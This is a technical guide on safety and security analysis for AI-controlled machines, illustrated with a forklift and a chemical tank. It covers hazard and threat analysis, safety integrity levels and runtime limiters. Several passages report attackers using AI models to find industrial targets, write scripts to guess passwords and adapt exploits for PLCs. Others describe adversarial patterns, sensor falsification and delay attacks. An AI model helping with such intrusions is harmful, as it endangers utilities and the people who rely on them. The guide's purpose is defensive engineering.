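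Security assessments show that humanoid robots contain a lot of ordinary computing. In an earlier study, *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025), Surve and colleagues catalogued 39 attacks and 35 defences and used them to score three robots: Pepper, Digit and the Unitree G1 EDU. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They reflect how well each robot's defences match the catalogue, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a robot has withstood a determined attacker.

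Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 robot. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, they report that it sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They considered its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, yet one layer of its encryption used a fixed key. The study covers one model and mainly shows a privacy problem and a way to use the robot to attack other systems. It gives warehouse owners a reason to list the outgoing connections a robot makes on its own as well as the ones they set up.

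Access control does the most good on the links between machines, but owners often neglect it there. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, attackers struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, and utilities in at least seven US states reported incidents. The attackers targeted internet-accessible programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to cut controllers off. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run their equipment by hand for a sustained period, though Minnesota officials said drinking water there remained safe.

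Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the company Everpure, says in the article that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough. CISA added that some connections ran through mobile modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed without documenting them. A drawing of the loop based on the plant's paperwork would omit those modems, so somebody has to walk round the plant and look for them.

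The last point on the loop is the moving equipment. Physical sabotage is an old threat, but a learned controller can make it harder to notice. If someone partly blocks the tank's outlet, the AI system may treat the rising level as a change in demand and keep adjusting the inflow to compensate, so the process looks busy but normal to the operator.

### Whether a fooled model means a fooled machine

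Researchers have shown many times that a few stickers can make a model misread a road sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks change what the vehicle does. They ran representative attacks that hide stop signs from a detection model against a complete driving system, including the vehicle's motion. None of the attacks made the vehicle break a traffic rule.

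They found two reasons. The earlier attacks assumed unrealistic sizes for the sign in the camera image, and their designers had ignored how the vehicle moves and how the rest of the driving system uses the detections. A vehicle gets many chances to see the sign. Suppose a pattern makes the forklift's model miss a stop sign in 90% of camera frames, and the camera captures 30 frames during a three-second approach. If the frames were independent and one sighting were enough to stop the forklift, the model would miss the sign in all 30 frames only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30).

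Real frames are not independent. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, so 4% is optimistic. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that took the vehicle's motion into account, and it raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70 percentage points. Their work suggests that an attack's success rate against a model alone is a poor guide to its effect on the whole machine, and can either overstate or understate it.

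Later work on commercial cars partly supports the sceptics. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) found that some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular commercial system, but success across systems was much lower than earlier studies suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to keep it hidden for the car's whole approach. The same memory should help an attacker trying to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough.

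Experiments that follow the error further provide evidence on the other side. Lou's LiDAR attack passed through perception and prediction and still caused collisions. Surve and colleagues include physical objects that cause system-level perception failures among documented cases. An accident also shows that perception errors can get through a complete commercial system, though no attacker was involved. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but it had lost track of the pedestrian's position and then began to pull over with the person still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene in time.

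The dispute depends on how much stands between the model and the actuator. In the systems Wang tested, tracking and planning software smoothed out isolated mistakes. When an agent's language model issues the driving decision, there is less to correct it, so the results for signs are more worrying than those for stickers, even though Burbano's team measured the model's output. A tampered level sensor on the tank stays wrong for hours, so the argument that the AI system gets repeated chances to correct a mistake does not apply.

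An operator can deal with this by recording, next to each attack in the list, whether anyone has shown it to work on a model alone, in a simulation of the whole machine, or on real equipment. An attack that has only fooled a model should stay on the list, but it shouldn't take money away from fixing an exposed controller. A supplier who dismisses such attacks because the rest of the system will catch them should be able to provide test results that show this.

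### How many attacks have physical effects

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 the year before. They included only deliberate attacks in the public record that affected industry, buildings, infrastructure or transport, and consider the total an underestimate. "Physical consequences" covers injuries, damaged equipment and delayed production. An attack that locks office computers counts if it forces the factory to stop, even if the attackers never accessed the factory's own systems.

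Peterson (2026) reports in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* that ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, caused 23 of the 57 incidents, down from 45 in 2024. Ginter's team suspects that ransomware also caused most of the incidents with an unknown culprit, and stresses that attacks by states and hacktivists doubled. Peterson replies that these attacks rose from 7 to 14, that attacks by states alone fell from 6 to 3, and that percentages are not much use with numbers this small.

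Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, sells hardware that separates industrial networks, and the report recommends such hardware. The count is still useful because the company publishes every incident behind it and opened its summary with the fall in the total. None of the incidents it singles out from 2025 involved deceiving a learned model. Most were of familiar kinds, such as a production shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover and an incident in which someone misoperated a Norwegian dam for several hours through equipment exposed to the internet.

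The forklift's owner should therefore expect ransomware on the job server long before a carefully designed pattern on a pallet. But past figures are a weaker guide to the future. In one week, the attacks on Minnesota's water systems reached more than half as many sites as there were incidents worldwide in 2025. These numbers are not directly comparable, since one incident can affect many sites and not every affected utility suffered a disruption. Still, they show how quickly a small annual total can change.

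Attackers may also be preparing to do more than they have so far. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites researchers at the industrial security company Dragos, who report that several groups are now mapping control loops inside plants and learning how to disrupt the process. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, says in the same article that organised criminals mostly want money and have little interest in hurting people. Katell Thielemann of Gartner is more concerned, because AI can help anyone with a motive make sense of public manuals and drawings.

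### What AI changes for the attacker

In an early example of that help, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the intrusion at the utility, based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious AI-written scripts.

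The attacker already had access to the utility's office network and showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. The attacker asked Claude to explore the network, and Claude found a server that linked the office side to the plant. It identified the server as important and its single-password login as a promising way in. It then researched the vendor's documentation, assembled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the plant's control systems.

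Within hours, the AI recognised an industrial target that a person without an industrial background might have overlooked. It also wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept improving it during the intrusion. But the techniques were publicly known, and an ordinary password that was hard to guess was enough to stop them. Dragos concludes that the models made the attacker faster and the plant easier to find, but added no new way to attack industrial equipment.

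In a harder test in 2026, researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt a working attack on one model of PLC to a similar model, without the source code. They succeeded, but only after steering the AI away from dead ends and helping it interpret the device's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of AI sessions, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the AI could run its own code on the controller, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes. A later attempt to turn the result into a tool for lasting remote control destroyed the device.

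The company concedes that the same researcher might have done the initial job faster and more cheaply without AI. That is fair for the model it used, Claude Opus 4.6, but that model is no longer among the most capable. The cost and the amount of help needed have probably fallen since, so a defender would be unwise to plan around either figure. The destroyed controller shows that an attacker who relies on AI may wreck equipment without meaning to, a risk that a threat list would miss if it considered only what attackers intend.

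By August 2026, attackers were using AI against controllers in the field. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targeted product range includes controllers built for safety functions. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They believe the attackers are still exploring and preparing, and they report no physical damage.

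The agencies' assessment sounds more alarming than Forescout's, but the two covered different tasks. The scripts in the advisory use a freely available software library to exploit known weaknesses and poor passwords on controllers that anyone can find from the internet. Forescout's researchers had to work out the internals of a closed device. So far, AI seems to save attackers the most effort on equipment that its owners have left exposed and poorly secured.

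Forescout now advises against relying on the need for specialist knowledge of industrial control as a reason to put an attack near the bottom of the threat list, though this used to be reasonable. The access an attacker needs is more reliable to record, because an AI model cannot send a setpoint to the tank's controller without a connection to it, and someone still has to enter the warehouse to put the sticker on the pallet.

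## Working out which attacks can cause injury or damage

Some attacks could make the forklift crush a person, while others would only leak the warehouse's floor plan. Sorting them takes two kinds of analysis. Hazard analysis starts from a harm, such as the forklift hitting someone, and works back to its causes, while threat analysis starts from an attacker and works forward to what that attacker could achieve. Both lead to the machine's commands, because an attack on the AI usually has to change, block or delay a command to hurt anyone.

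CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft European standard on protecting machines against tampering, has the designer identify hazards through the usual machinery risk assessment before assessing threats. It uses this order on the grounds that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards" and only let someone bring about a known one, by pushing the machine outside its safe range or weakening a safety function. The standard was in its final vote in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*.

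This reasoning depends on a complete list of hazards, and a list written with accidental faults in mind may leave out some that an attacker could cause. For example, an intruder on the job server could park ten forklifts in front of the fire exit at once, which no ordinary fault would do. Someone should therefore go through the list again and ask what else a person could cause on purpose.

### From each AI output to an actuator

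The analyst first lists all the AI's outputs and traces each one until it reaches an actuator or a person who will act on it.

| AI output | Where it goes | What it can move | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift: steering, speed and fork commands | Straight to the motors and brakes | The truck and its load | The truck hits someone or tips over |
| Forklift: report that an aisle is clear | The job server, which routes the other trucks | Other forklifts | A truck enters an aisle where someone is kneeling |
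| Forklift: alert that a camera is dirty | A technician | Nothing directly | A truck that sees badly stays in service |
| Tank: inflow setpoint | The conventional controller | The inlet valve | The tank overflows |
| Tank: demand forecast | Operators of the process upstream | Upstream pumps, if the operators follow the forecast | A vessel upstream overfills |

The commands and the setpoint are easy to find, but a list of control signals would leave out the other three outputs because they look like information. For AI agents that use outside tools, Hatami and colleagues recommend including every tool call that triggers a physical action.

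Few plants seem to have worked out which attacks can cause injury or damage. Nozomi Networks (2026) announced a survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly affect a physical process, a safety system or the continuity of operations. Nearly two thirds called attacks on AI systems or operational data a top risk or an emerging priority.

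The 11.9% figure is rough. Nozomi and its co-sponsor BlastWave both sell industrial security products, and the announcement gives no sample size. Takepoint Research collected the answers through a four-to-five-minute anonymous online form. Some respondents may also have had little to map, since only 7.9% had deployed AI for more than one industrial security function.

### Four questions about each command

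Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that could lead to a hazard. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs, the movement produced false signals in the landing sensors. The software registered these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected, but nobody had put them in the software requirements.

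For each command, the analyst using this method works out what happens if the controller doesn't send it, sends it when it shouldn't or in the wrong amount, sends it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

| Question | Forklift: brake command | Tank: new setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The truck keeps going towards a person | Demand falls, but the inflow stays high |
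| Wrong | The truck brakes hard with a raised load and tips over | The setpoint is 40 litres a minute when the next stage draws 25 |
| Mistimed | The brakes engage 0.3 seconds late | The lower setpoint arrives when the tank is already full |
| Wrong duration | The brakes release before the truck has stopped | Does not apply |

The last question applies only to continuous commands. The tank's AI system sends each setpoint once, so a setpoint that stays in force too long counts as a case where the next setpoint was missing or late.

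Each answer becomes a sentence that names the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. One sentence for the forklift would be: "The driving model sends the brake command too late while a person is standing in the truck's path, so the truck hits them." The sentence has to include the situation because braking is usually safe but sometimes dangerous.

Leveson and Thomas also insist that analysts keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard should stop it, because the safeguard may not work. This rule is useful against attackers, who may target the safeguard first.

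The analyst then lists the reasons why each unsafe command might occur, including any attacks from the earlier list that could cause it. A brake command could come late because the processor overheated, an update installed a slower model, or malicious software used up the processor's time. Attacks that lead to no unsafe command, such as theft of the floor plan, go back to the ordinary security process, though the analyst should note if the plan would help someone carry out a more dangerous attack.

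*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces the use of STPA for security to Young and Leveson, who called their version STPA-Sec. Learned models make one step harder. In conventional software, an engineer can read the rule that triggers the brakes and see when it would fail, but a neural network has no such rule. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. For analysing a forklift, Berger's worked example in *STPA Guide* may be more useful because it comes from autonomous work machines.

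Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, and cost much less. They promote the method, and the comparisons they cite come from workshops devoted to it, so a buyer needn't accept their claim about cost. The four questions take little time to try on a machine with only a few commands.

### A brake command that arrives 0.3 seconds late

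Suppose the forklift relies on its learned model to detect people up to 2.5 metres ahead. It travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *a* is deceleration. It covers 1 metre while reacting and 1.33 metres while braking, so it stops after 2.33 metres, 17 centimetres short of a person detected at 2.5 metres.

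An attacker now installs a program on the truck's computer that does nothing but keep the processor busy, so the model takes 0.3 seconds longer to produce each result. The truck travels 1.6 metres before it brakes and needs 2.93 metres in total to stop. It hits the person at about 1.1 metres per second. If the truck and its load weigh 4,000 kilograms, the energy at impact is about 2,600 joules.

The attacker has not stolen or altered any data. The camera images are genuine, and the detections and brake command are correct. A security review that checked only for leaked or altered data would find nothing wrong.

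| Situation | Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Room left in the 2.5 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.17 m |
| Under attack | 2.00 | 0.8 | 2.93 | None; 0.43 m too far |
| Under attack, slower | 1.79 | 0.8 | 2.50 | None; stops at the edge |
| Under attack, slower still | 1.70 | 0.8 | 2.32 | 0.18 m |

A speed cap of about 1.79 metres per second is just low enough for the truck to stop inside the zone. A cap of 1.70 also restores the original spare room of about 17 centimetres. Either cap works only if the attacker hasn't slowed down whatever enforces it.

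The security team can also use the calculation to set a limit on extra delay. At 2 metres per second, the spare 17 centimetres allow about 0.08 seconds. Any longer delay is a hazard, whatever its source. An untested model update, for example, might add 0.2 seconds, which would be hazardous even with no attacker involved.

These figures all assume the person stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1 metre per second would cover another 1.8 metres before it stopped, so the zone would have to be at least 4.2 metres deep even without an attack. The safety engineer has to check that the zone is deep enough for normal use before working out how much of the margin an attack could remove.

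### Rating impact and feasibility

After identifying which attacks lead to unsafe commands, the analyst decides which to deal with first. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles*, the catalogue entry for ISO/SAE 21434, describes risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility. A forklift manufacturer can use the same method.

The impact rating has four values: severe, major, moderate and negligible. The software company itemis explains that the analyst rates damage separately for safety, finances, operations and privacy, and may add other categories. The safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), so the security team can't choose its own.

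Feasibility is higher for attacks that take less effort. One method in the standard scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attacker would need. The table gives plausible ratings for five attacks on the forklift.

| Attack | Safety impact | Largest other impact | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software delays the model by 0.3 seconds | Severe | Operational: moderate | Medium |
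| An intruder on the job server sends a truck down a closed aisle | Severe | Operational: major | High if the server is exposed |
| A printed pattern hides a person from the model | Severe | Operational: negligible | Low |
| Ransomware locks the job server | Negligible if the trucks stop safely | Operational: severe | High |
| Someone copies the training images | Negligible | Privacy: major | Medium |

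According to itemis, the usual practice is to combine the categories by taking the highest rating. That would rate the ransomware and the late brake command as equally severe, and the ransomware would come first because it is easier to carry out. The warehouse should keep the safety column separate, so that low feasibility doesn't push a possible injury down the list. Feasibility ratings also go out of date, and AI tools have already reduced the effort that some attacks require.

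A wrong impact rating can hide a hazard. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 and applied both to a driverless car's camera system. In the hazard analysis, late perception makes the car fail to brake or steer in time, and no driver can take over soon enough to help. In the threat analysis, an attacker slows perception with flickering lights, but they rate the impact as only medium. They rate another version of the delay, in which the results reach the planning software late, as a low risk that the manufacturer can accept and monitor.

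Pavlitska and colleagues were demonstrating a procedure and had no particular car to measure. Given the forklift's stopping distance, however, a delay of 0.3 seconds leads to a collision. An assessor who sees "medium: late response" in a supplier's threat analysis should ask for the calculation behind it.

### Safety integrity levels and security levels

Safety engineers and security specialists both use scales from 1 to 4, but the scales are not equivalent. IEC 61508 defines each safety integrity level (SIL), the reliability required of a safety function, by a range for how often the function may fail dangerously. It sets one group of ranges for functions that rarely have to act and another for functions that act often or all the time.

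| SIL | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often needed: average rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

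The switch that closes the tank's inlet belongs in the first set and the forklift's brakes in the second. At SIL 2, the braking function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. IEC 61508 also sets design and development rules for each level, because software mistakes don't occur at a measurable random rate.

Security levels (SLs) in IEC 62443 describe the attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) summarises them. The examples in the last column are for the tank.

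| SL | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or unintended | A technician connects to the wrong controller |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation | Someone tries default passwords found online |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, knowledge of industrial control | A criminal group studies this type of controller |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, high motivation, knowledge of industrial control | A state prepares to sabotage the plant |

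Braband writes that there is "no simple match" between safety integrity levels (SILs) and security levels (SLs). A SIL is measured in failures per hour or per use, while an SL has no unit. Either can also change without the other. If the tank's switch meets SIL 2 but anyone on the network can reprogram it, an attacker can make it fail every time. A strong password fixes that but doesn't keep the switch from sticking.

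Safety and security requirements overlap at the lower end. Of the 41 requirements for security level 1 (SL 1) in the part of IEC 62443 that Braband examined, railway safety standards cover more than half, and good practice usually meets about another quarter. SL 1 covers casual mistakes, which endanger a safety system whether or not they are classed as security problems. Braband therefore proposes SL 1 as a minimum for every safety-related railway signalling system, and there is no obvious reason to set a lower minimum for forklifts.

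A 2015 draft of another part of IEC 62443 included a method for calculating security levels from risk. The analyst scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the scores, and divided the result by 4, the value used for tolerable risk. A correction and some rounding then gave the security level. The draft failed its vote. Braband's main objections are that the method fitted badly with the rest of the series, where the security level depends on the attacker, and that it multiplied scores that only show rank order.

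Multiplying likelihood by impact can rank attacks differently depending on how the scales are numbered, because the numbers are only labels for words such as "minor" and "critical". Suppose one attack has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 on five-step scales, and another has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3. Their products are 5 and 6, so the second looks worse. If the steps were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the products would be 16 and 8, and the first would look worse.

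A German railway guideline avoids the problem by starting with the attacker's capabilities. An attacker with medium resources and knowledge of the particular system gives a provisional security level (SL) of 3. The analyst may subtract one level if the attacker has to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the possible damage is limited, but never more than one level in total. Braband thinks the method may concentrate too much on the attacker, and adds a conventional risk matrix as a check. Warehouse operators should be cautious about subtracting a level because the attacker has to come to the site, since lorry drivers and agency workers walk in every day.

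### Attackers choose the moment

Multiplying the chance of an attack by the chance that the protection fails can also mislead. Suppose a consultant estimates that someone will try to overfill the tank once in 50 years, and the switch that closes the inlet fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The result is one overflow in 5,000 years, which sounds acceptable.

The calculation is valid only if the attack and the switch's failure are unrelated. An intruder who can read the maintenance schedule will wait until technicians bypass the switch for its annual test. The switch then gives no protection, and the estimated overflow rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 50 years. An attacker may also attack the protection itself. In 2017, intruders got into a Triconex safety controller at a petrochemical plant and were discovered through its integrity checks, apparently after they made a mistake.

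Ratings based on how often a situation arises have the same weakness. ISO 26262 ratings include exposure, the share of time a vehicle spends in situations where a fault would be dangerous. If the forklift carries a raised load for only 1% of its working day, a random emergency stop will rarely tip it over. An attacker who can trigger the stop remotely and watch the truck through a camera will wait until the load is raised.

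The consultant's estimate of "once in 50 years" is no better founded. *The Notion of Security Risk* says that safety engineers can ask how often a running system enters a dangerous state by accident, but the chance of an attack depends on who knows about the weakness. That chance can rise overnight when someone publishes the details, as Braband also points out. CENELEC's draft says that the probability of malicious use "cannot be predicted", and that analysts can judge the risk only by its effect on functional safety.

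IBF Solutions says the standard weighs the likelihood of a successful attack, but the steps it lists are closer to measuring feasibility. They score how exposed the machine is, what the attacker can do and how much time is available. The result is a safety-related security level from 0, for a completely isolated network, to 3, for an attack that is highly probable or almost certain. The name makes this level easy to confuse with a SIL or an SL.

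Some researchers try to correct the calculation instead of abandoning it. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) models safety and security risks in connected vehicles as dependent on each other, using copulas, which are mathematical functions that describe how two uncertain quantities vary together. This avoids assuming that the risks are unrelated, but the method still needs a probability for the attack, and nobody has the data to estimate one for a new kind of machine.

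The safer approach for the tank is to assume that a feasible attack happens at the worst moment, then work out what protection remains. Failure rates are useful again here for the parts the attacker can neither reach nor observe. A float switch with no network connection, and no bypass that an intruder could learn about, should still stop a first attempt 99 times in 100.

### One analysis or two

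Safety and security teams can analyse the machine together, or work separately and exchange results. Braband argues for separating the work as far as possible, because a safety authority has to accept the safety assessment, which is difficult if it rests on somebody's opinion about attackers. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a training presentation for the process industries, adds that engineers can validate a safety design and freeze it, but security gets worse unless somebody keeps patching. If one document covered both safety and security, each new software flaw would reopen the safety approval.

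PERA's presentation, based on a draft of the IEC specification TS 63069, also shows how the exchange could work. The safety team analyses the hazards and decides which safety functions will deal with them. It passes the major hazards and their worst consequences to the security team, which makes an initial assessment and divides the plant into zones and conduits. If the initial risk is too high, a detailed security assessment follows, and the two teams merge their requirements into one consistent set. If the teams can't reconcile their requirements, they go back to the scope of the project.

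Critics doubt that safety and security work can be divided so neatly. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, criticises the 2019 guide that preceded the specification for relying on too strong a notion of a protected "security environment" and for its incomplete risk analysis. A post on a system safety mailing list, *IEC TR 63069*, argues that the demands of safety and security partly conflict, so specialists who each look after only their own concern will not produce a sound system. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that separate assessments of robots can miss attacks that pass through software, sensors and actuators in several steps.

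Leveson and Thomas describe a security measure that caused this kind of trouble. A car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. To prevent this, somebody had to ask in which situations a car moves with its engine off, which is the kind of question STPA prompts. Putting safety and security staff in the same room would not have been enough without that question.

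A similar problem could be less obvious in the forklift. Suppose the security team decides that the truck should verify every message between the camera and the model, which takes 0.1 seconds. The check is sensible, and the safety team's calculation is correct for the truck without it, but with the check the truck needs 2.53 metres to stop in a 2.5-metre zone. Hatami and colleagues give a more extreme case from electricity grids, where a protective relay works on a 4-millisecond cycle and one method of detecting forged signals needs 15 to 20 seconds of data.

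International standards are moving towards separate safety and security analyses that share information. According to BSI, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 sets security requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. If engineers find a foreseeable security risk in that analysis, they must protect against it throughout the system's life. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

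Separate analyses work well for the tank because its AI system has one output that commands equipment, the process engineers know what flow the tank can take, and the two teams can list what they need from each other on a page. They work less well for the forklift while its learned model is the only thing that detects people, because almost any change to the software can affect the stopping distance. For the forklift, the two teams should analyse the brake and steering commands together, but can analyse the job server and the training data separately.

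Whichever arrangement the company chooses, the safety team should give the security team its time limits as well as its list of hazards. The security team should tell the safety team about every feasible attack on a safety function and every delay that its own measures add. Both teams should review this information after each software update and each newly discovered weakness. One named person should keep track of the forklift's spare 0.08 seconds, since either team could use up that time without telling the other.

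## Limiting what the AI can make the machine do

The forklift has 0.08 seconds to spare because only its learned model detects people. A designer can end that dependence by putting a simple, independent limiter between the model and the motors to block or override commands outside fixed bounds. An attacker who controls the AI can still delay the forklift, send it to the wrong place or stop it from working, but also has to defeat the limiter to make it hit someone.

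### From proposed command to movement

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general pattern. A primary controller, which may be a person or a learned model, does the machine's job. A separate mechanism checks every command and changes any that would make the machine unsafe. On the chemical tank, the sequence would be:

1. The AI system proposes an inflow setpoint of 40 litres a minute.
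2. The limiter reads the level and the outflow, and works out whether the tank could still avoid overflowing if this setpoint applied until the next check.
3. If it could, the limiter passes the setpoint on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the limiter either substitutes the nearest safe setpoint or hands over to a simple fallback controller, which cuts the inflow or closes the inlet.
5. The fallback controller stays in charge until the level has dropped far enough or an operator resets it.

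The check has to look ahead, because a rule violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The limiter therefore has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed.

Designers disagree about whether step 4 should adjust the command or replace the controller. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) describe the trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A filter that adjusts commands has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. Switching to a fallback controller, known as the Simplex architecture, avoids this. But if engineers can prove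 the fallback safe only in a small region, the learned controller has to stay inside that region too. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by preparing several fallback controllers and choosing between them at run time. Their design stayed safe when they injected faults.

Adjusting the AI's command works well for the tank, because a slightly lower setpoint is still useful. When a forklift is close to a person, switching to the brakes is easier to test than adjusting the command.

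A limiter's check does not depend on how the AI works, so engineers don't have to verify it again whenever the model changes. If a forklift's limiter has its own scanner, a new driving model that runs 0.2 seconds slower matters much less, because the limiter still brakes at the same distance. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a limiter does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. A poor driving model makes the limiter act more often, which gives it more chances to fail. Hobbs and colleagues also want limiters not to intervene needlessly. If a forklift stops ten times a shift for no visible reason, somebody will look for a way to switch the limiter off.

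Most limiters check only the next few metres or seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres, and proposes also checking whether a high-level command keeps the vehicle out of restricted regions and able to finish its task. A forklift could avoid every collision and still enter an aisle that the supervisor had closed. The limiter can prevent this if it holds its own list of closed aisles, but anyone who can edit that list then has some control over where the forklift goes.

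### The control barrier condition

A fixed maximum setpoint is the simplest limiter, but the safe inflow depends on how full the tank is. Control engineers often account for this with a control barrier function, a formula for the remaining safety margin. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) surveys the method and its uses in robotics.

The function is written *h*(*x*). *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines the safe region as every state in which *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, with *h*(*x*) = 0 at its edge. The aim is that a machine that starts inside the region never leaves it. The limiter achieves this by accepting only commands that satisfy

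d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

- *x* is the state, meaning the quantities that describe the machine at this moment, such as the volume of liquid in the tank.
- *h*(*x*) is the margin. For the tank, it can simply be the free space in litres.
- d*h*/d*t* is how fast the margin is changing. It is negative while the tank fills, and the command affects it because a higher inflow uses up free space faster.
- α is a positive constant, chosen by the engineers, that sets how quickly the machine may use up the margin it has left.

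If α is 0.05 per minute, the tank may lose free space at a rate of no more than 5% of the remaining amount per minute. Free space shrinks at the rate of inflow minus outflow, so the condition limits how far inflow may exceed outflow. The table is based on an assumed outflow of 25 litres a minute to the next stage.

| Free space (litres) | Largest permitted excess of inflow (litres/min) | Highest permitted setpoint (litres/min) |
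|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 55 |
| 300 | 15 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 26 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without a limiter, an intruder who sent a setpoint of 40 to a tank with 600 litres free would make it overflow after 40 minutes. This limiter allows the setpoint for the first 20 minutes, because it is harmless while the tank has plenty of room, and starts to lower it when 300 litres are free. After 40 minutes, about 110 litres are still free and the setpoint is just over 30. The free space keeps shrinking more and more slowly but never reaches zero.

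A large α lets the AI fill the tank quickly until it is nearly full, which leaves little time for a slow valve to respond, but a small α makes the limiter interfere when there is no danger.

The formula for the forklift's margin has to combine its speed with its distance to a person, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. In a similar example by Hobbs and colleagues, the highest safe speed is the square root of 2*ad*, where *a* is the braking deceleration and *d* is the distance to the obstacle (their example sets *a* to 1). A forklift that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and is 3 metres from a person may therefore travel at up to 3 metres per second if its brakes act instantly. The true limit is lower because real brakes take time to act.

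A computer checks the machine at intervals, not continuously. For this case, *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) requires the margin at the next step to be at least (1 − γ) times the current margin, with γ between 0 and 1. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's proposal.

The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the machine behaves like its model. If the inlet valve has jammed open, for example, the tank will keep filling even after the limiter lowers the setpoint to zero.

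### A false reading defeats the calculation

The limiter uses an estimate of the true state *x*, based on sensor readings that attackers can falsify. If someone tampers with the level sensor so that the tank appears to have 600 litres free when it has 100, the limiter will permit inflow to exceed outflow by 30 litres a minute when the safe figure is 5. A setpoint of 40 then passes the check, and the tank overflows in under seven minutes, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

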